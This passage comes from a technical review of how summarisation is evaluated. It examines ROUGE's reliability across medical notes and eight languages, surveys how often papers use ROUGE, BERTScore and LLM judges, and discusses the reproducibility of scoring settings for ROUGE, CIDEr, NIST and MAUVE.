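Five clinicians checked a small sample of the automatic judgements and agreed with 19 of 20 decisions about support. In a larger check, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 90% of the "supported" labels and 86% of the "unsupported" ones. If Claude was right in every disagreement, and the same rates hold for the doctors' facts, the supported share would be:

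0.188 × 0.90 + 0.812 × 0.14 = 0.28

That is higher than 18.8% but still a minority.

Nobody rated the overall quality of these summaries, so the study doesn't show which ones doctors would find useful. But it shows that a higher ROUGE score on such references is poor evidence that a model has summarised the notes better. To test summarisation, researchers could remove unsupported facts from the references or give the models the missing information.

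### Eight languages

ROUGE was designed for English, where spaces separate words and most words have few forms. In Hebrew, *bayit* means "house", *habayit* "the house" and *babayit* "in the house". A program that splits text at spaces treats these as three unrelated words, so a summary can use the right noun and still not match the reference summary. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so such a program can't separate them.

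Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, tested metrics on two languages from each of four types:

- Isolating languages, in which most words have a single part: Chinese and Yoruba.
- Agglutinative languages, which join several distinct parts into one word: Japanese and Turkish.
- Mildly fusional languages, in which one ending can combine several meanings: Spanish and Ukrainian.
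- Highly fusional languages, which fuse more into each word: Arabic and Hebrew.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarised 400 news articles in each language. In an earlier attempt, the ratings were too similar to be useful, so the researchers damaged a third of the summaries. They replaced words with their dictionary forms, reordered sentences, swapped names or added an irrelevant sentence. Native speakers then rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and completeness. Their average agreement (alpha) was 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness.

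The researchers report that ROUGE-1's correlation with coherence was 0.20 for isolating languages, 0.27 for agglutinative languages, 0.11 for mildly fusional languages and −0.25 for highly fusional languages. They conclude that overlap metrics are less reliable for fusional languages. The results for individual languages do not fit this conclusion. The table gives Pearson correlations for standard ROUGE-L and for ROUGE-L with multilingual BERT's tokenizer, which splits words into smaller pieces.

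| Language | Coherence, standard | Coherence, split | Completeness, standard | Completeness, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Yoruba | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Japanese | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Turkish | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Ukrainian | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
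| Hebrew | −0.26 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.49 |

The negative result comes entirely from Hebrew. Arabic is also highly fusional, but its correlations are slightly positive and close to those for Ukrainian and Chinese. Splitting words into pieces raised Hebrew's correlations from clearly negative to the highest in the table but barely changed most of the others.

The choice of tokenizer therefore decides whether ROUGE-L appears useful or worse than useless for Hebrew. The attached prefixes are a plausible reason, but perhaps not the only one. Mondshine and colleagues note that some ROUGE programs filter out non-Latin characters. Such a program would reduce a Hebrew summary to little more than its numbers and any names in Latin letters.

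The combined figures for each type of language may also mix different rating scales. The Hebrew coherence ratings reportedly average 3.8, with a standard deviation of 1.1, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 4, so the Hebrew raters may have used a longer scale. That wouldn't affect correlations within Hebrew, but combining those ratings with the Arabic ones would mix differences in scale with differences in quality. The Japanese results are also weak evidence because they come from only one crowd worker and 188 ratings.

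Outside Hebrew, no correlation in the table is above 0.34, although the damaged summaries should have made the task easier by widening the range of quality. COMET, a language model trained on human ratings of translations, did better than ROUGE in several languages. Its correlation with completeness was 0.24 in Chinese, 0.23 in Arabic and 0.25 in Ukrainian. But in Turkish, ROUGE-2 did better on coherence, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.21 for COMET.

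### Languages with little training data

Many languages have few or no human ratings of summaries, and different automatic scores can favour different systems. In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) compared language models given only an instruction with mT5, a smaller model they trained on news summaries in many languages. On Khmer, mT5 had a ROUGE-1 score of 38.2, while Aya-101, the best of the smaller language models, had 15.6. On Sorani Kurdish, the scores were 45.2 and 23.9.

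The trained model, mT5, led on most of the five automatic metrics, but ROUGE, BERTScore and an LLM judge differed somewhat on which systems were best. As with BRIO on English news, part of mT5's lead may come from familiarity with the references. The researchers suspect that LLM judges are less reliable in these languages, which would make the disagreement harder to settle without native speakers.

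ROUGE had one clear use here, which was penalizing answers in the wrong language. Two of the smaller models, Mixtral and Llama 3, often answered in English when asked for a summary in another language. In Amharic, Georgian, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, English made up more than 30% of their output on average. Some of these answers were plausible summaries and others were apologies for being unable to do the task. An English answer shares almost no words with a Khmer reference, so ROUGE scores it near zero, which is correct when the reader asked for Khmer.

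## Surveys of published papers and audits of scoring software

Researchers still use ROUGE widely despite its mixed record. For *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues collected papers from three language technology conferences (ACL, EMNLP and INLG) in 2023 and 2024. They searched titles for words beginning with "summar" and discarded papers on other subjects. ROUGE appeared in 79% of the remaining papers and BERTScore in 44%. Both figures are slightly low because some of these papers had no summaries to score.

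*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger survey, covering papers up to the end of 2025. It used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences, then analysed the 3,334 on the main kinds of text generation. About 22% of these covered summarisation, where ROUGE and BERTScore were still the dominant metrics. SummaC, the most common metric for checking a text's consistency, appeared in only 28 papers.

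The other three metrics are far rarer. The table compares Yang's counts with those of Schmidtova, Mahamood and colleagues, who read 110 papers from 2023 themselves for *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024).

| Metric | Uses, Schmidtova and colleagues | Papers, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 92 | 1,838 |
| BERTScore | 40 | 886 |
| CIDEr | 8 | 247 |
| MAUVE | 8 | not listed |
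| NIST | 7 | not listed |

Both columns cover more than summarisation. The first counts uses, so one paper can count several times. The second seems to cover about 8,000 papers on all kinds of text generation, because its totals are too high to come from only the 3,334 papers. If so, ROUGE appeared in about 23% of papers and CIDEr in 3%. The true shares may be lower, since human checkers confirmed only 72% of the papers that the language models had marked as using automatic metrics on generated text.

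Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers used LLM judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge compared its judgments with people's.

### Reasons for choosing a metric

Papers rarely explain why they use a metric. Schmidtova and colleagues found no stated reason for 77% of the uses they recorded. For another 10%, the reason given was to follow earlier work. Agreement with human judgement was the reason given for only five of more than 600 uses.

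Many papers also don't state which quality a score is meant to measure. Yang and colleagues had two people check 50 papers, and both found a stated quality for only 11% of the mentions of ROUGE. Some papers used ROUGE to measure relevance, others the reuse of text, and others grammar and redundancy. A reader who sees ROUGE rise by a point therefore often has to guess what the researchers think has improved.

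Some researchers use ROUGE while openly doubting it. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025), a paper on controlling the length of generated text, acknowledges that ROUGE doesn't correlate strongly with human judgement but is still the main score in many studies, "including ours". It also reports BERTScore and an LLM judge's ratings, which is sensible because a change in length alone can alter ROUGE F1.

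Speed is one practical reason to keep ROUGE. In *AllSummedUp*, a study of whether metrics' published results can be reproduced, Herserant and Guigue (2025) scored the 1,600 rated summaries in *SummEval* on a single graphics processor. ROUGE took 11 seconds, while G-Eval, an LLM judge running on a 27-billion-parameter model, took 80 minutes to rate coherence alone. A team whose rivals have all published ROUGE scores also needs its own for comparison.

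Neither reason concerns validity, so ROUGE's popularity isn't evidence that it measures quality, though the lack of stated reasons doesn't prove it was the wrong choice. The surveys only record what researchers did. To show whether a score was informative, researchers have to compare it with something readers care about.

In the blog post *why is rouge so popular*, Reiter (2022) looked for evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful summaries are in practice and knew of none. ROUGE had predicted usefulness poorly in a student project, and the few earlier studies Reiter knew of hadn't found good correlations either. Reiter also mentions work on summaries of medical consultations, which doctors correct before anyone else uses them. These corrections show directly how much work a summary saves or causes.

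### One summary, many ROUGE scores

Two papers can report "ROUGE-L" but calculate it differently. Suppose the eight-word reference is "The court blocked the law. Ministers will appeal." and a system writes the eleven-word summary "Ministers are appealing after a defeat. The court blocks the law."

Three settings affect the ROUGE score here: stemming, sentence splitting, and whether the paper reports recall or F1. Stemming lets "blocks" match "blocked" and "appealing" match "appeal". Sentence splitting affects ROUGE-L, which depends on word order. If the program treats each text as one long sequence, it can match the words about the court or those about the ministers, but not both, because the two sentences appear in a different order in each text. If it compares the texts sentence by sentence, it can match both.

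| Score | Recall | Recall, stemmed | F1 | F1, stemmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE-L, one sequence | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L, by sentence | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The same summary can get a ROUGE-L score from 0.42 to 0.88. This is an extreme case because the texts are short and their sentences are in reverse order, but small effects matter too. When a summary and its reference both have 50 words, one extra match adds two points to ROUGE-1 F1 on a 100-point scale. If stemming adds one match in every fourth summary, the average rises by half a point, which is about the typical lead of a new system over the next best.

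Stemming every system's summaries would raise all the scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. Copying a competing system's score from a paper that used different settings is a greater danger. Rescoring that system's summaries with the same program and settings avoids the problem, provided its developers have published the summaries.

### Missing settings and faulty programs

Most papers don't give readers enough information to notice such a mismatch. According to Schmidtova and colleagues, 62.6% of the papers that used ROUGE gave no details of the implementation, such as which software they used. Readers can sometimes find the settings in a paper's code, which 70% of the ACL papers and 75% of the INLG papers released. But more than 40% of the released code came with no documentation.

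The largest audit of ROUGE is Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a systematic review of more than two thousand publications. Grusky found that papers routinely left out settings needed to reproduce their scores, and that differences in settings were common and affected the results. Many papers also used non-standard ROUGE programs with faults that produced incorrect scores. The overall effect on published results is hard to estimate because papers rarely name their software, so readers usually can't tell whether a score is correct.

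Unreported settings also affect studies that test ROUGE. Herserant and Guigue tried to reproduce the correlations between ROUGE and the *SummEval* ratings that were reported in the paper introducing BARTScore. The paper says that ROUGE compared each summary with the references for its article, but doesn't specify whether all 11 references were used or how the scores were combined.

The reproduced correlations differed from the published ones. For ROUGE-2 and fluency, the Spearman correlation was 0.06 instead of 0.159. ROUGE-2 agreed with people better than ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on coherence, consistency and fluency in the published results, but it wasn't the best version on any quality in the new ones. A researcher would therefore have chosen a different version of ROUGE depending on which results they read.

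LLM judges have the same problem, and they have more settings to record. G-Eval's published correlation with fluency was about 0.44, but Herserant and Guigue obtained −0.01 with Gemma 3 as the judge. They list a different model, a changed prompt and different software versions as possible causes of such gaps. A company may also withdraw the model used for a published result, which makes an exact repeat impossible.

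A paper can report its scoring settings well in a few lines. Casola and colleagues name their ROUGE program and list its settings: stemming on, common words kept, no length limit, and either the highest or the average score over the references. They also note that, with several references, the program leaves out each one in turn and averages the results, a method called jackknifing. Schmidtova and colleagues recommend programs such as SacreBLEU, which produces a short record of the BLEU settings that can be pasted into a paper.

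### What to report for CIDEr, NIST and MAUVE

No comparable audit exists for the other three metrics, but their formulas show which settings can change a score.

| Metric | Settings that a paper needs to report |
|---|---|
| CIDEr | original or CIDEr-D; texts used for the document counts; stemming; how the program splits words; number of references; scale |
| NIST | references used for the weights; longest n-gram; how the program splits words; whether it scores the whole test set together or each text separately |
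| MAUVE | embedding model; number of texts from each source; number of clusters; maximum text length; scaling constant; software version; random seed |

For CIDEr, the source of the document counts matters most. Scores weighted with counts from the test set aren't comparable with scores weighted with counts from COCO's image captions, even for the same summaries. The version name also matters, because only CIDEr-D has a length penalty. Of the 247 papers in Yang's count, 242 appear under plain "CIDEr" and one under "CIDEr-D", although software usually uses CIDEr-D. The language models that extracted the names were told to standardise them, so some papers may have named the version more precisely than these figures suggest.

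CIDEr's scale can also confuse readers. CIDEr-D already includes a factor of 10, and captioning papers often multiply it by another 100 for display. The 106.3 that Rennie and colleagues reported is therefore a similarity of about 0.106 out of a possible 1. A summarisation paper that doesn't multiply by 100 would report the same result as 1.063.

A NIST program that counts sequences of up to three words can never give a higher score than one that counts sequences of up to five. The choice of references used to calculate the weights can change the score much more than this limit does.

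Papers that use MAUVE need to report the most settings because each step of its calculation involves a choice. Naming the software isn't enough, since its default number of clusters may depend on how many texts the user supplies. Two teams could run the same command and get scores that aren't comparable because one team had more summaries. Papers should also report the MAUVE score between two halves of the human summaries.

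### MAUVE in a summarisation paper

Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025), in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, used ROUGE-L, BERTScore and MAUVE to check whether their method harmed the quality of summaries. The method focuses a summary on a chosen topic by making related words more probable as the model writes. They tested several variants on two small language models, with 25 or 50 news articles per experiment.

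According to the paper, MAUVE "correlates well with human evaluations for text quality". The evidence comes from ratings of GPT-2's web text, not summaries. The claim may also hold for summaries, but the original experiment can't establish that.

The paper also describes ROUGE-L as particularly useful for judging fluency and coherence, but in the *SummEval* results, ROUGE-L's correlations with both qualities were no stronger than chance could produce.

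The small sample is also a problem for MAUVE. At the usual ratio of one cluster for every ten texts, 50 summaries make only five clusters. By the same approximation as for larger samples, two sets of 50 texts from the same source would score between about 0.87 and 1.00. Braun and colleagues name the software they used, but their description of the metrics includes neither the embedding model nor the number of clusters.

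When the researchers increased the probability of topic words by different amounts, ROUGE-L and BERTScore stayed stable while MAUVE varied considerably. They interpret this as a sign that MAUVE is sensitive to changes in topical emphasis. With so few summaries, the variation could also be due to chance. It could also come from how the summaries ended. The researchers limited them to between 80 and 90 tokens, which may have cut some off mid-sentence, and MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings depends heavily on the last few tokens. Repeating the runs with different articles and removing unfinished sentences would help separate these explanations.

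Braun and colleagues conclude that their best variant, which boosts only topic words that already have a fairly high probability under the model, makes summaries more focused without lowering their quality. They acknowledge that they did no human evaluation. One person could compare the original and adjusted summaries in about a day, since there are only 50 articles and each summary is under 100 words. A test that small would reveal a large loss of quality, but not a slight one.
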